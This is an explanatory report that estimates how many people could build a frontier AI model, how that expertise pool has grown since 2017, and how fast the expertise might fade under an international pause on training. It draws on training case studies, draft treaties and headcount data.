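# How many people can build frontier AI, and how fast that expertise would fade

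## What it takes to build a frontier model, and what could be forgotten

Frontier AI models are the most capable general-purpose AI models at a given time. A few companies train them, using the largest amounts of computing. Most are large language models, programs that predict how a text continues, one token (a word or piece of a word) at a time. A model's behaviour depends on its parameters, billions of numbers that nobody sets by hand. The training run, a long computation on thousands of chips, gradually adjusts them to improve the model's predictions. Engineers measure the size of a run in FLOP. One FLOP is one arithmetic operation.

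The people who build frontier models learned part of the work only by doing it. Some researchers and campaigners now propose to stop training more capable models, possibly for decades. Whether anyone would still know how to start again after that long depends on how many people have the expertise and how fast it fades. Estimates of the expertise pool, meaning the people who could build a frontier model if someone supplied the chips and the money, range from hundreds to millions, depending on who counts as able. Almost nobody has measured how fast the expertise fades in AI, so most of the evidence comes from other industries that stopped and tried to restart. Nuclear weapons design is the classic case in which people feared that expertise would be lost.

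### Explicit and tacit knowledge

The usual definitions of explicit and tacit knowledge come from Donald MacKenzie and Graham Spinardi's 1995 work on nuclear weapons, quoted in *Learning to build the bomb* (Carrigan, 2007). Explicit knowledge is whatever people can put into words or symbols, and so can store, copy and send to strangers as papers, drawings or computer code. Tacit knowledge "has not been (and perhaps cannot be) formulated explicitly". People get it from practice or from someone who already has it, usually face to face.

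Carrigan gives the example of Iran's centrifuge programme. The engineers had the materials and plenty of information, yet many of their centrifuges went out of balance and flew apart. They eventually found that the technicians had assembled the parts with bare hands when they needed fabric gloves. A trace of sweat was enough to unbalance a machine turning at 60,000 revolutions a minute or more.

The instruction to wear gloves would have been easy to write down, but either nobody had done so or nobody had told the Iranians. The definition therefore covers both details that happen to be missing from the documents and judgement that may be impossible to write down. A laboratory facing a shutdown could preserve many of the missing details by writing more, but it would have to guess which ones matter, and people often find that out only when someone leaves one out.

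### Making a model, step by step

Frontier companies publish little about how they work, so the best public accounts describe smaller models. *The Smol Training Playbook* (2025) describes in great detail how Hugging Face, a company that hosts and publishes open AI models, built SmolLM3, a 3-billion-parameter model trained on 11 trillion tokens of text.

**Data.** The training data is mostly web text, with computer code and mathematics added. Much of the work at this step is public and free to download. Two filtered web collections alone gave Hugging Face's SmolLM3 team 5.1 trillion tokens. The hard part was choosing the proportions, because published recipes are useful only to someone who can tell when not to follow them. A published paper recommended 25% code, but the team settled on 10% after the higher share lowered scores on English-language tests. Training on scientific papers can make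 a small model worse, even though they look like the best text available. In the company's earlier projects, published methods for choosing the mixture automatically did no better than careful trial and error.

**Small experiments.** Because a full run is too expensive to repeat, engineers first test each design choice on short runs or small models. They rely on scaling laws, which describe how a model's prediction error (its "loss") falls as computing grows. Predictions based on these laws can be quite precise. *Marin preregistered the loss for a 1e23 FLOPs MoE run* (Liang, 2026) reports that the Marin project, an open laboratory that publishes its training runs, announced a predicted loss of 2.252 before a run of 10²³ FLOP and then achieved a lower loss.

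The method is public, but newcomers lack a sense of which experiments are worth running. They need one because design choices interact and no team can test every combination. Published reports leave out most of this effort. *Mechanism-Driven Monitors for Preemptive Detection of LLM Training Instability* (2026) repeats the well-known accounting of 2.788 million chip-hours, or about $5.6 million, for the Chinese model DeepSeek-V3. That figure excludes all the earlier research and test runs. Tunstall, who worked on SmolLM3, says in *The Secrets to Training World-Class LLMs* that most of the decisions that mattered never reach the final paper.

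**Splitting the work.** Training software has to divide one computation among hundreds or thousands of chips. In one method, tensor parallelism, each chip holds a slice of the model's large tables of parameters, and the chips combine their results at every step. These methods are well documented. Megatron-LM, a widely used public program for splitting the work, has about 93,000 lines of core code. Hugging Face also published a free manual based on more than 4,000 experiments with up to 512 chips, according to The Decoder.

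The company had written the manual, but its own training code still had a bug. SmolLM3 trained smoothly for two days, with nothing wrong in the logs. At about one trillion tokens, the team compared it with saved copies of its predecessor, which had little more than half as many parameters, and found that the new model was doing worse at the same point in training. They had tested nearly every difference between the two runs, with the obvious exception of tensor parallelism, so they trained a small model with it and without it. The version with it was worse. The software had given every chip in a group the same random seed, so slices of the model that should have started with unrelated values started with correlated ones. The fix took a couple of lines of code, but the team discarded the trillion tokens of training and started again.

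Hugging Face diagnosed the problem within a day of seeing the gap. It credits this speed to having tested everything else beforehand, a habit it developed in earlier runs. The corrected code is now public, so anyone can use the fix without having learned the lesson behind it.

**Watching the run.** Large training runs break often. *OPT* (2022) reports that in two months of training a 175-billion-parameter model on 992 chips, hardware failures forced at least 35 manual restarts and the replacement of over 100 machines. The loss can also jump for no visible reason. *Off-Axis, On Purpose* (2026) reports that this happened roughly twenty times with Google's PaLM model, and that the engineers recovered by going back to a saved copy and skipping some of the data.

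Marin's log of its 32-billion-parameter model shows what a diagnosis looks like from the inside. The team did this, by the account in Google Open Source Blog's *Training Marin 32B* (2025), while working mostly on other projects. For the first 70,000 steps (a step is one adjustment of the parameters, here after about 30 million tokens) the loss kept jumping and falling back. The team asked around. Some people told them the run was doomed and others that it looked acceptable. They decided that jumps which healed quickly were harmless, but began to intervene anyway:

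- At step 56,400 they tightened the cap on the gradient, the computed correction to the parameters, from 1.0 to 0.2.
- At about step 72,200 they began trimming unusually large updates. On a tip from an outside researcher they also tried skipping such updates entirely. The jumps became milder but did not stop.
- Around step 80,000 the loss jumped and did not come back to its old level. The team rebuilt the internal records of the optimizer (the algorithm that turns gradients into updates) and restarted. This bought a few thousand quiet steps.
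- They then swapped in a different optimizer, which looked good for a while and failed too.

By now they suspected the attention mechanism, the part of the network that relates tokens to one another. They added QK-Norm, which rescales the numbers that attention compares to keep them from growing too large, and resumed training from the parameters saved at step 80,000. The loss rose briefly but recovered within about 10 billion tokens, and the jumps disappeared.

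The team knew other laboratories had reported that QK-Norm helps, but as Marin wrote in a shorter account, "We just thought it wasn't a **necessary** idea, not for us." They had some reason to think so. Their own 8-billion-parameter model and a trial at 70 billion had both been stable without it, and Marin's retrospective notes that Meta seems to have trained much larger models without it. The team had all the explicit knowledge but no way to tell whether it applied to them, and advisers with more experience disagreed on how worried to be.

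Even the largest companies face this uncertainty. Lockwood's *GPT-4.5* excerpts a talk in which OpenAI staff described training GPT-4.5, a very large model from early 2025. Once the run had started, they spent "a lot of" time "watching loss curves", and when something looked really bad, it turned out to be fine about half the time. They also investigated a crash that would have been easy to ignore, since it occurred only once in every hundred or thousand steps. Knowing which anomalies to ignore is about the closest this work comes to tacit knowledge that nobody can write down.

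**Further training.** Pretraining produces a model that continues text, and post-training turns it into an assistant. Engineers train the model on example answers, then on judgements of which answers are better, then by rewarding correct results. These techniques are published, and most of the work is in repeating them. Interconnects' *Managing frontier model training organizations (or teams)* describes Tülu 3, an open post-training project from the research institute Ai2. The project ran from mid-July to 21 November 2024 and had more than 20 authors. The team evaluated about 1,000 saved versions of the model, and at least 80% of the experiments used the smallest model in the family.

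Two estimates, both one practitioner's impressions, bear directly on forgetting. The first is that two to four engineers could apply the documented Tülu recipe, whereas pushing the frontier takes about ten times the resources of repeating well-documented work. The second is that a team that had worked on the problem all year without a break would have finished about a month sooner, which roughly indicates how much a short interruption delays the work.

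### What one person knows and what only a team knows

Some of this expertise is in individual engineers' memories. When SmolLM3's loss curve looked noisier than it should have after a software change, the engineers remembered a shuffling bug from years before and knew where to look. Engineers can take that kind of knowledge with them to another employer or out of the field.

Other knowledge is held by the team as a whole. OpenAI's chief system architect said of GPT-4.5 that many streams of work had to come together in a short time. Interconnects observes that a company can do good research on the parts and still fail to "put it together", for instance because managers block the flow of results from the people training models to the people deciding what to train next. Sociologists call this collective tacit knowledge. One of them, Harry Collins, argues that it is held by communities, and *Where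 Polanyi Meets Galois* (2026) agrees. If so, a laboratory that disbands immediately loses some of its ability, even though its former employees are as skilled as before.

How much this matters depends on what the team has to do. Hugging Face think that two or three people with enough chips could probably pretrain a model like Llama 3 today. Weights & Biases' *OpenAI opens up about Pre-training GPT-4.5* likewise reports that OpenAI could by then have retrained GPT-4 with far fewer people than it took the first time. Both claims are about repeating old work with new tools, so they are weak evidence about what frontier work requires, but a restart after a pause would begin with that kind of repetition.

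### What a pause would stop

Here, a pause means an enforced stop to training more capable AI models, with a stated length and scope. *An International Agreement to Prevent the Premature Creation of Artificial Superintelligence* (Scher, Abecassis et al., 2025) provides a detailed draft. A coalition led by the United States and China would prohibit training runs above 10²⁴ FLOP, require approval and monitoring for runs between 10²² and 10²⁴, and allow smaller runs without either. The agreement would also restrict research that advances AI toward superintelligence, but people could keep using existing models. It might last decades.

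How much practice people would still get depends on the scope of a pause. By the usual rule of thumb (six operations per parameter per token), SmolLM3 took about 2 × 10²³ FLOP, so the draft would permit a similar run with approval. Marin's 32-billion-parameter run took about 1.2 × 10²⁴ FLOP and would be just over the limit. Other proposals set different caps. *International Agreements on AI Safety* (2025) lists caps from 10²¹ FLOP, which would rule out both runs, to 10²⁵, which would allow both. A cap of 10²⁵ would leave considerable room for practice, but how much the research restrictions would reduce it depends on how strictly inspectors interpret them.

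The "Pacing the Frontier" statement of July 2026, which Clark reprints, makes a different proposal, which is to slow down. It calls on the US government to support tools to "deliberately pace the frontier of automated AI development". Dean Ball, who signed it, has in mind a temporary slowdown to a rate still much faster than today's, according to a remark quoted in Zvi's *The Pacing of the Frontier*. People would forget little of their expertise during a slowdown like that.

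### The pool as a stock

The pool of experts grows when people train for the work, or when laboratories hire from neighbouring fields and teach the recruits. Hiring from a rival only moves expertise between laboratories. The pool shrinks when people lose their skills through disuse, change careers, retire or die.

A pause speeds up the loss of expertise through disuse and career change. It also means fewer newcomers gain that expertise, because they pick up tacit knowledge by working beside people who have it, and little is passed on when that work stops. *Automation, AI, and the Intergenerational Transmission of Knowledge* (2025) makes the general point that expertise passes on through joint production, with the expert's time as the bottleneck.

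Suppose the inflow stops entirely and the pool loses a fixed share *d* of its members each year. After *t* years a pool that began with *S* people has *S*(1 − *d*)^*t* left. If a restart needs at least *M* people, the pool falls below that level after

*t* = ln(*S*/*M*) / −ln(1 − *d*) years.

If the pool lost 5% of its members a year, a rate chosen only for illustration, 60% would remain after ten years and 8% after fifty. Whether that would delay a restart depends on how large the pool was to begin with. A pool three times as large as a restart needs would fall short after about 21 years, and one a hundred times as large after about 90. The question for the rest of the inquiry is whether a pause of ten to fifty years would shrink the pool enough to delay a restart, and by how long.

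The formula is too simple in at least two ways. The loss rate would not be constant, because skills would start to fade from disuse early, while most of a young workforce would not retire or die for decades. Some losses are also reversible. An engineer who has not worked on a training run for eight years may need only some months of practice to be useful again, so the time it takes to relearn matters as much as the number of people who have forgotten.

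## How many people could build a frontier model today

Five of the published estimates come from one paragraph of the draft treaty by Scher and colleagues. They wanted to know whether governments that banned some AI research could track the people able to do it, so they estimated the number of such people under five increasingly loose definitions.

| Who counts | Number | Basis |
|---|---|---|
| People critical to frontier development | hundreds | One laboratory head's remark in an interview |
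| Technical staff at top AI companies | about 5,000 | Lists of contributors to six models, rounded up |
| Attendees of top AI conferences | about 70,000 | No stated source |
| Employees of relevant hardware companies | about 1 million | Staff totals of ten companies |
| People with basic technical AI knowledge | millions or tens of millions | Users of AI and coding websites, students of one online course, software developers |

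These groups are roughly nested, one inside another. The hardware group is mostly separate, though, because few people have worked in both chip manufacturing and AI research.

### What the five numbers rest on

The estimate of 5,000 people is the best documented. Scher and colleagues added up the people whom companies credited for six models and got 2,708: 470 for OpenAI's GPT-5, 1,135 for Google's Gemini 1.5, 559 for Meta's Llama 3 and, from Chinese laboratories, 199 for DeepSeek-V3, 177 for Alibaba's Qwen3 and 168 for Moonshot's Kimi K2. Anthropic and xAI disclose too little to be counted this way, so Scher and colleagues added nearly 2,300 people, almost half of the final estimate, to cover them and any other company with enough talent.

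The counted half has problems too. Google credited almost seven times as many people as Moonshot, but the lists don't show how much of the difference comes from a bigger team and how much from more generous crediting. The lists also date from different years, so a researcher who changed employers in between could be counted twice.

The hardware figure of 896,000 is much too large for this estimate. More than half of it comes from Samsung, with 263,000 employees, and Huawei, with 208,000, and both employ huge numbers of people who make or sell phones and other consumer goods. Scher and colleagues themselves think the crucial hardware researchers may number only a few thousand. This report excludes hardware workers altogether, because its definition of the expertise pool assumes the chips are already available.

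The outermost figure combines several overlapping groups: 8 million users of Hugging Face's website in April 2025, 4.8 million people who have taken a machine-learning course by Andrew Ng, and an estimated 47 million professional software developers. Very few of them could train a large model, but a laboratory could recruit beginners from among them.

In *Verifying Restrictions on Frontier AI Research*, published in June 2026, Scher (2026), one of the treaty's drafters, estimates that "thousands or tens of thousands" of researchers are relevant to frontier development, and calls tens of thousands a reasonable overall estimate. He took the range from the earlier figures rather than making a new count, and judged which part of it mattered for monitoring a ban. His number should be higher than the number of people who could build a model, because an inspector has good reason to include people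 who could contribute one useful idea to a forbidden project, even if they have never worked on a large training run.

Scher also guesses that criminal penalties would cut the effort going into frontier research to between 1% and 10% of its earlier level, though he calls the figure speculative. He is estimating how many people would be willing to keep working, and a ban would not immediately reduce the number who know how to build a frontier model.

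### The smallest estimates, and who makes them

The table's figure of "hundreds" comes from David Luan, who ran Amazon's AGI research lab. (AGI, artificial general intelligence, usually means AI that can match people across most intellectual work.) In a 2025 interview that Scher and colleagues quote, Luan said he would trust fewer than 150 people "with a giant dollar amount of compute" to develop a frontier model. He is well placed to judge, since he was an early research leader at OpenAI and helped develop GPT-2 and GPT-3 (Heath, *Amazon is betting on agents to win the AI race*). But trusting someone with that budget is a stricter test than whether they could do the job. Because one failed run can waste a fortune, a manager will turn down many people who would probably have succeeded.

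Another widely repeated figure, fewer than 1,000, comes from an interview with Naveen Rao, then head of AI at the software company Databricks, in The Verge's *The AI talent wars are just getting started* (2024). The interviewer suggested the number when he asked whether Rao would put the researchers who can build a new frontier model at under 1,000. Rao answered "Yeah", and neither of them mentioned a count of such researchers.

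Rao's figure of 1,000 also leaves out people who are essential to building a frontier model. He was thinking of top researchers, and compared the search for them to looking for the basketball player LeBron James. Scaling a model up is a large part of building it, but Rao said this work "is not AI talent, per se. It's infrastructure talent", a group he saw growing.

Both men were competing for the people they described as rare, so their claims call for some caution. An employer who has paid an enormous sum for a researcher, or for a start-up that employs several, has to justify the price to investors, and scarcity is the obvious justification. The Verge spoke to Rao in the week Databricks announced a $10 billion funding round, most of it to buy shares from employees. He acknowledged that what companies pay for small teams "sounds ridiculous" but argued that it was not.

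Even a recruiter who doesn't exaggerate can misjudge how many people could build a frontier model. Recruiters know whom they tried and failed to hire, but they seldom learn what the people they never considered could have done with a year's practice. Only a few companies can afford the largest training runs, and each run has room for a limited number of people, so few people would have experience even if many more could learn the work.

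High pay doesn't prove that few people could do the work either. Dagens PS's *OpenAI-anställda får 30 miljoner var* (2026) reports that OpenAI's British subsidiary had 110 employees in 2025, and that its accounts show £87 million in pay and £168 million in share-based compensation. That comes to about £2.3 million per employee, although the share figure is an accounting cost, not money the staff received. Rao's own example suggests another reason for such pay. He described a programmer whose code runs every time anyone uses an OpenAI model, and who by Rao's reckoning saved the company $4 billion. At that scale it pays to hire the best person over the second best, even when the gap between them is slight. A company with only the second best would still have a model, but its costs would be higher.

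The same interview offers some evidence against extreme scarcity. Rao observed that Meta started years after OpenAI and Anthropic and basically caught up, and that xAI caught up extremely fast. He attributed this to slowing progress at the frontier, but one would also expect it if capable people were easier to find or train than a player like LeBron James.

Estimates by people who want a pause deserve the same scrutiny, because a treaty looks more practical if inspectors have only a few thousand people to follow. To their credit, Scher and colleagues rounded their staff estimate up.

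### How many people work at the laboratories

Company headcounts are more reliable than impressions of talent, but they include many people who have no part in training models. The best recent figure is Anthropic's, because the company had to report it to the US securities regulator before selling shares to the public. Anthropic had about 940 employees at the end of 2024 and 5,300 on 30 September 2026, according to IBTimes UK's *Anthropic's Potential $1.5T IPO Could Turn Early Employees Into Centi-Millionaires* (2026). Some of them work in sales and operations (Rai, *Anthropic's internal Claude usage value exceeds monthly employee costs*, 2026).

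Anthropic has grown so fast that at least four in five of its employees must have joined within the previous 21 months, even if nobody left. Some arrived with experience from other laboratories, but many others can't have worked on more than one or two generations of models from start to finish.

Public headcounts for the other American companies are less reliable. Informal counts put OpenAI at about 4,500 people, with plans to nearly double within the year, and Google DeepMind at about 6,000. A similar count put Anthropic at 2,500, less than half the figure in its filing, so the OpenAI and DeepMind counts may well be too low by now. Meta's total headcount is of little use because most of its staff do other work. Contributor lists are a better guide than headcount for Meta, DeepSeek, Alibaba and Moonshot. For xAI there is neither a usable contributor list nor a firm headcount.

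### A worked example

No AI company publishes how many of its employees have run a large training job. Here "run" means being in charge of some part of the job while it was under way, such as the data, the software that divides the work, or the decision to go back to a saved copy when the loss jumped. The only way to estimate the number for Anthropic is to multiply its headcount of 5,300 by a series of shares, and all the shares below are guesses.

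| | Low | Middle | High |
|---|---|---|---|
| Total staff | 5,300 | 5,300 | 5,300 |
| Share in technical jobs | 40% | 50% | 60% |
| Share of those who work on training models, as opposed to products, security or internal tools | 20% | 30% | 40% |
| Share of those who have had charge of part of a large run | 10% | 20% | 40% |
| **People who have run a large training job** | **about 40** | **about 160** | **about 510** |

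The contributor lists provide a rough check on the second share. Before the last step, the table gives a range of about 420 to 1,270 people who work on training models, with a middle estimate of 795. OpenAI credited 470 people for GPT-5 and Google credited 1,135 for Gemini 1.5, so the range is at least plausible for a company of this kind.

The last share matters most and has the least evidence to support it. A large training run needs many people to prepare data and build tools, and far fewer to monitor it and decide what to do when something goes wrong. But engineers can also get this experience on the many smaller runs that laboratories never name publicly.

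Applying the same last step to the 5,000 technical staff at all the top companies gives 500 to 2,000 people, with a middle estimate of 1,000. That estimate's agreement with Rao's figure is not evidence for either number, because a different guess would have changed the estimate. Luan's figure of 150 is 3% of the 5,000, which is believable as the share who could lead a whole frontier project but seems far too low for the share who have run part of one.

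This calculation leaves out two groups. The first is people who have run a large training job and then left for a university, a start-up or early retirement. They still have the experience, at least for now. The second is people who have trained models below the frontier, such as the teams behind SmolLM3 and Marin's 32-billion-parameter model. They have met many of the same problems, but on far fewer chips, so whether they belong in the pool depends on how big a training job must be to count as large.

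### Looking outside the laboratories

All these counts start from companies already known for AI, so they would miss capable people who work elsewhere. In *How much technical talent is there?*, Schons, Bermejo and colleagues (2026) looked for some of them in IT consultancies, which supply other businesses with technical staff and projects. They hoped to find researchers who could work on AI safety.

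They began with 2,121 organisations, found through personal contacts, web searches, a business database and the affiliations on research papers. Of these, 403 offered machine-learning consulting. Together they employed 3,269,000 people, far too many for anyone to interview or even to read about, so the researchers set out to estimate the number of qualified people from LinkedIn profiles:

1. Two people independently rated 585 résumés, deciding whether each one met the study's definition of technical machine-learning research talent. The sample included staff from OpenAI, Anthropic and Google, so that there would be enough positive cases.
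2. From 421 of those résumés the researchers extracted words that were typical of qualified or unqualified people, and turned them into keyword filters.
3. They also had three language models judge résumés, choosing the models and instructions that agreed best with the human ratings. This was impossible for the largest firms, because the data set with full résumés left out companies with more than 50,000 employees.
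4. They combined the results in a probit model, a statistical method that converts several imperfect signals into a probability. Repeating the calculation on random resamples of the data (bootstrapping) gave a range of estimates for each firm.

The median estimate was 1,121 people, about one employee in 2,900, with an 80% interval from 252 to 3,165. The method detected none of them at 126 of the firms. Firms with fewer than 1,000 employees had about half of these people but only roughly 1% of the total staff.

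The interval is wide because it is hard to find something this rare with an imperfect test. Measured against the human ratings, the final method recognised 79% of the qualified people and wrongly accepted 7.4% of the others. Among 3.27 million people, that error rate would produce around 240,000 false hits, against fewer than 900 correct ones if the true number is near 1,100. Counting hits would therefore be useless. The estimate has to start from an assumption about how common qualified people are in such firms (a prior), and it depends heavily on that assumption.

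The estimate depends heavily on the prior, as a check on known AI companies shows. The method estimated that Anthropic, which then had 2,000 employees, had nine machine-learning researchers. Schons and colleagues call this implausibly low. They say this happened because the prior suited consultancies, where such people are rare, and because for Anthropic the method used only keywords and did not have language models read individual résumés. With priors chosen to fit AI companies, the method gave high counts for OpenAI and Mistral, a French AI company. The result is therefore better evidence that consultancies employ hundreds or a few thousand such people than that they employ exactly 1,121.

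The researchers also tested some firms. They approached 97, more than half of them from outside the group of 403. Twenty applied, and eight took part in a three-day trial in July and August 2025. They had to implement a method that makes a model unlearn information in stages and build it into existing evaluation code. Three companies scored above 90%, and two more earned a conditional recommendation. AI agents based on GPT-5 and Claude Opus 4.1, both new at the time, scored between 30% and 40%.

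Some people outside the famous laboratories can do difficult machine-learning work at short notice, but that doesn't mean they could build a frontier model. The trial lasted three days, used an existing model and did not involve keeping thousands of chips running for months. Schons and colleagues also noticed that even very good consultancies wanted an outside "vision holder", a senior researcher who would decide what to aim for. A restarted laboratory could use these people in its teams, but it would have to find leaders elsewhere. If all 1,121 counted as equals of the 5,000 technical staff, they would enlarge that group by about a fifth. Universities, start-ups and ordinary technology companies would add more people, whom the study was not designed to count.

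### Why the definition matters more than the data

Better data could narrow each of these estimates considerably. The top of the consultancy study's interval is about 13 times the bottom. In the worked example, the high result is 12 times the low one, and a laboratory could remove most of that uncertainty by asking its own staff. But changing the definition from Luan's small group of trusted people to everyone who writes software for a living multiplies the answer by more than 300,000. The right definition depends on how the estimate will be used, so it can't be determined by a survey.

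To compare the pool with what a restart needs, we have to count both in the same way. If a restart needed 168 contributors, as many as Kimi K2 had, a pool of 5,000 would be about 30 times the need. (How small a team could manage is a separate question.) If the pool lost 5% a year, the purely illustrative rate used earlier, and gained no newcomers, it would take about 66 years to fall below 168. If we count only people fit to lead, the pool might be 150 and a restart might need five of them, which gives the same ratio and again about 66 years.

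Estimates of how many people could build a frontier model and how many are needed should use the same definition. Comparing Luan's 150 leaders with Kimi K2's 168 contributors would wrongly suggest that the world already has too few people to build one.

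## How the pool has grown since 2017

The pool's growth rate, like its size, depends on who is included. Nobody has counted the same group in the same way every year since 2017. Existing counts cover conference authors, people named on model reports, staff, and companies, and their growth rates range from under 20% to about 200% a year.

### The first estimates

In 2017, many news stories repeated the claim that fewer than 10,000 people worldwide had the expertise to create machine-learning systems. The figure came from Element AI, a Montreal start-up that sold AI services and so had some interest in making experts look rare. According to IndustryWeek's *Just How Shallow is the Artificial Intelligence Talent Pool?* (2018), the company later explained that it had searched only for people active at academic AI conferences in the previous seven years. That search missed anyone who built such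 systems for an employer and never published.

In December 2017 the Chinese internet company Tencent put the number at 200,000 to 300,000, including people who apply AI in industry. Two months later Element AI searched LinkedIn for people with a PhD, certain technical terms in their profile and experience with the usual programming tools, and found 22,000. Without a limit on when the PhD was awarded, the count rose to at most 90,000. IndustryWeek reported that the narrower search counted only PhDs awarded since 2015, but BetaKit's *Element AI global talent report finds Canada has third-largest concentration of AI* reported that it counted only those awarded no later than 2015, to allow for years of work experience. It is therefore unclear whether the 22,000 were mostly beginners.

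Later in 2018, Diffbot, a company whose software collects facts from the web, found 720,325 people with machine-learning expertise, according to Xconomy's *Diffbot’s A.I. Engine Draws Global Map of Machine Learning Expertise*. CSET, a research centre at Georgetown University, attributed the differences between estimates to the lack of an accepted definition of an "AI expert".

Most of the apparent growth in Element AI's count of researchers publishing at conferences came from adding conferences. The count rose from about 5,000 in its first report to 22,400 in its second, but the first report covered three conferences and Element AI (2019) covered 21. VentureBeat (2019) gives the increase over 2017 as 19%, which implies about 18,800 authors in 2017, nearly four times the number first reported.

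### Authors at one conference

Counts of the people submitting papers to a single conference make a better series. NeurIPS, the Conference on Neural Information Processing Systems, is among the most selective in machine learning, and its organisers have long published statistics. In 2017, when the conference was abbreviated NIPS, 7,844 people submitted papers (NIPS, *opening remarks*, 2017). By 2019 the number had roughly doubled to 15,920 (NeurIPS, 2019), a growth rate of 42% a year.

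The more recent counts cover only authors of accepted papers, who numbered 9,617 in 2022 and 25,677 in 2025, an increase of 39% a year. The 2017 number has to be estimated. The conference accepted 679 papers that year, and submissions had roughly 3.4 authors each, so there were at most about 2,300 authors, and fewer if some people had more than one paper accepted. Voxel51's *NeurIPS 2023 and the State of AI Research* (2023) found 1,064 different authors on 411 papers in 2014, or 2.6 per paper, which would give about 1,800 for 2017. If the 2017 total was about 2,000, the number of authors grew about thirteenfold in eight years, or 38% a year.

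Part of this growth comes from longer author lists, since the number of accepted papers rose less than ninefold over the same period. A paper's fifth author may have contributed little to it.

In *Behind the Paper Explosion*, Li, Niu and colleagues (2026) found that the number of people submitting to ICLR, a younger AI conference, grew 25-fold from 2017 to 2025, or 50% a year. They found that the number of computer science authors on arXiv, a website where researchers post papers before formal publication, grew more slowly, from about 156,000 in 2021 to 309,000 in 2025, or 19% a year. Some of that growth comes from people who already published formally and now post their papers on arXiv too.

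### From the United States to China

The 2025 count comes from *Who's Ahead in the Global AI Talent Race?*, which Damien Ma and Binyi Yang published at the Carnegie Endowment in September 2026. They continued a project of MacroPolo, a think tank that has since closed. According to MacroPolo's *Methodology for Global AI Talent Tracker 2.0*, researchers for the earlier editions drew accepted papers at random (175 for 2019 and 186 for 2022) and looked up every author's education and employer. That gave them 675 and 867 people, with a margin of error of 7%.

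Ma and Yang used AI tools to trace 10,280 of the 2025 authors and 3,153 of those from 2022. The larger sample reduces random error but may have a bias that the small ones didn't. Hindustan Times' *The two-horse AI talent race* points out that the method works only for authors who keep structured online profiles, and that it over-represents academics. Ma and Yang think this affects the trend for Europe but not for the United States or China. The bias is still a drawback for studying frontier models, because companies build them.

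The shift between the two countries is too large for sampling problems to explain:

| Conference year | Working in the United States | Working in China |
|---|---|---|
| 2019 | 59% | 11% |
| 2022 | 46% | 27% |
| 2025 | 34% | 41% |

MacroPolo's smaller sample for 2022 gave 42% and 28%, so the choice of sample moves the result by a few points.

The American share fell while the number of people rose. If the shares hold for all authors, the number in the United States rose from about 4,400 in 2022 to 8,700 in 2025, while the number in China rose from 2,600 to 10,500. Few of the people in China had moved there from America. *Have Top Chinese AI Researchers Stayed in the United States?* (Sheehan and Zhuang, 2025) tracked 100 researchers with Chinese first degrees who were at American institutions in 2019. Six years later, 87 were still at American institutions and ten had moved to Chinese ones.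 Most of China's growth came from new researchers who trained there and stayed. A pause that bound only American institutions would have covered well over half of these authors in 2019 and would cover about a third now.

### Names on model reports

The 2017 paper that introduced the transformer, the network design behind most large language models, had eight authors. OpenAI's 2020 paper on GPT-3 had 31, and the company credited 470 people for GPT-5 in 2025. From GPT-3 to GPT-5, the number of people credited grew by an average of 72% a year.

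The 2017 transformer paper listed eight authors. How fast author lists have grown since then depends heavily on which later model is used for comparison. They doubled every year if the comparison is with Gemini 1.5, for which Google credited 1,135 people in 2024, but grew by 46% a year if it is with Moonshot's Kimi K2, which credited 168 in 2025. Llama 3 and DeepSeek-V3 give growth rates in between.

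People credited as contributors to a model may have done very different amounts of work on it. To estimate what companies spent on staff, Cottier, Rahman and colleagues (2024), in *The rising costs of training frontier AI models*, assumed that each contributor to GPT-3, GPT-4 and Meta's OPT had worked between 5% and 80% of full time on the model, with a median of 20%. If the 20% figure also held for GPT-5, its 470 contributors would amount to 94 people working full time. The staff estimate leaves out operations staff and data-centre employees, although large training runs depend on them too. Each company decides whether to credit such people.

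Teams have also grown because there is more work to do. OpenAI believed it could retrain GPT-4 with far fewer people than it needed the first time, which suggests that much of the extra staff were doing new things and that the number of people needed for any one model has been falling.

### Staff

Anthropic, founded in 2021, has grown faster than any of these lists. Its headcount rose by a factor of 2.7 a year between the end of 2024 and September 2026, but not all of the new staff train models, and those it hired from rivals were already in the pool.

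National figures avoid double counting of that kind, at least within one country. *China Narrows AI Talent Gap With U.S. as Research Enters Engineering Phase* (zhangxinyue, 2025) summarises a report that put China's AI research workforce at under 10,000 in 2015 and 52,000 in 2024, which is growth of at least 20% a year. The same report counted 633 researchers at Alibaba. Alibaba credited 177 people for Qwen3, so even at a company with a leading model, most AI researchers may not have worked on it.

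### Companies that have trained a large model

By mid-2025, Epoch AI, a research organisation that tracks AI models, had found 33 publicly known models trained with at least 10²⁵ FLOP. To find every such model, it reviewed releases from developers with enough chips, then searched public rankings for models that scored as well as those known to be above the threshold. The 33 models come from twelve developers: OpenAI, Google, Anthropic, Meta, xAI, Nvidia, Inflection, the French company Mistral, the Saudi oil company Aramco, and the Chinese companies ByteDance, Zhipu and Huawei.

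In 2017 no developer had built a model of this kind. GPT-4, released in March 2023, was the first. The number of developers then roughly tripled each year, though that rate doesn't mean much because it starts from one company.

The count of twelve is also uncertain. Where a company disclosed too little, Epoch AI often inferred the computing used from test scores. When it tested this method on models whose computing was known, its estimates were off by a factor of 2.2 on average. Inflection, Aramco and Huawei are barely over the threshold, and another 22 models might belong above it. DeepSeek, Alibaba and Moonshot aren't among the twelve, though few people would doubt that they know how to train a large model. More developers have probably passed the threshold since mid-2025.

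A fixed threshold also gets easier to pass as chips improve and budgets grow. By early 2025 the largest known training run, for xAI's Grok-3, had used an estimated 4.6 × 10²⁶ FLOP, 46 times the threshold. Only five of the twelve developers had a model estimated at a tenth of that or more: xAI, OpenAI, Google, Anthropic and Meta, whose model was still in training. Epoch AI's *How many AI models will exceed compute thresholds?* (2025) found that the number of notable models each year with more than a tenth of the computing used in the largest run has grown by about 11% a year since 2010. The trend is weak, and the historical median is three such models a year.

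The teams have become much larger, but there are still only a few places where anyone can learn to run the biggest training jobs. The likely reason is cost. Cottier and colleagues found that training a frontier model had become 2.4 times as expensive each year since 2016.

### Why the growth rates disagree

| What was counted | Start | End | Growth per year |
|---|---|---|---|
| Computer science authors on arXiv | 156,000 (2021) | 309,000 (2025) | 19% |
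| Authors of accepted NeurIPS papers | about 2,000 (2017, estimated) | 25,677 (2025) | 38% |
| People credited by OpenAI for a model | 31 (2020) | 470 (2025) | 72% |
| Anthropic employees | 940 (end of 2024) | 5,300 (September 2026) | 169% |
| Developers with a model above 10²⁵ FLOP | 1 (March 2023) | 12 (mid-2025) | about 200% |

The growth rates cover different periods, and the fastest come from the shortest and most recent ones, when investment was booming. The rates would differ even over the same years, because the counts measure different things.

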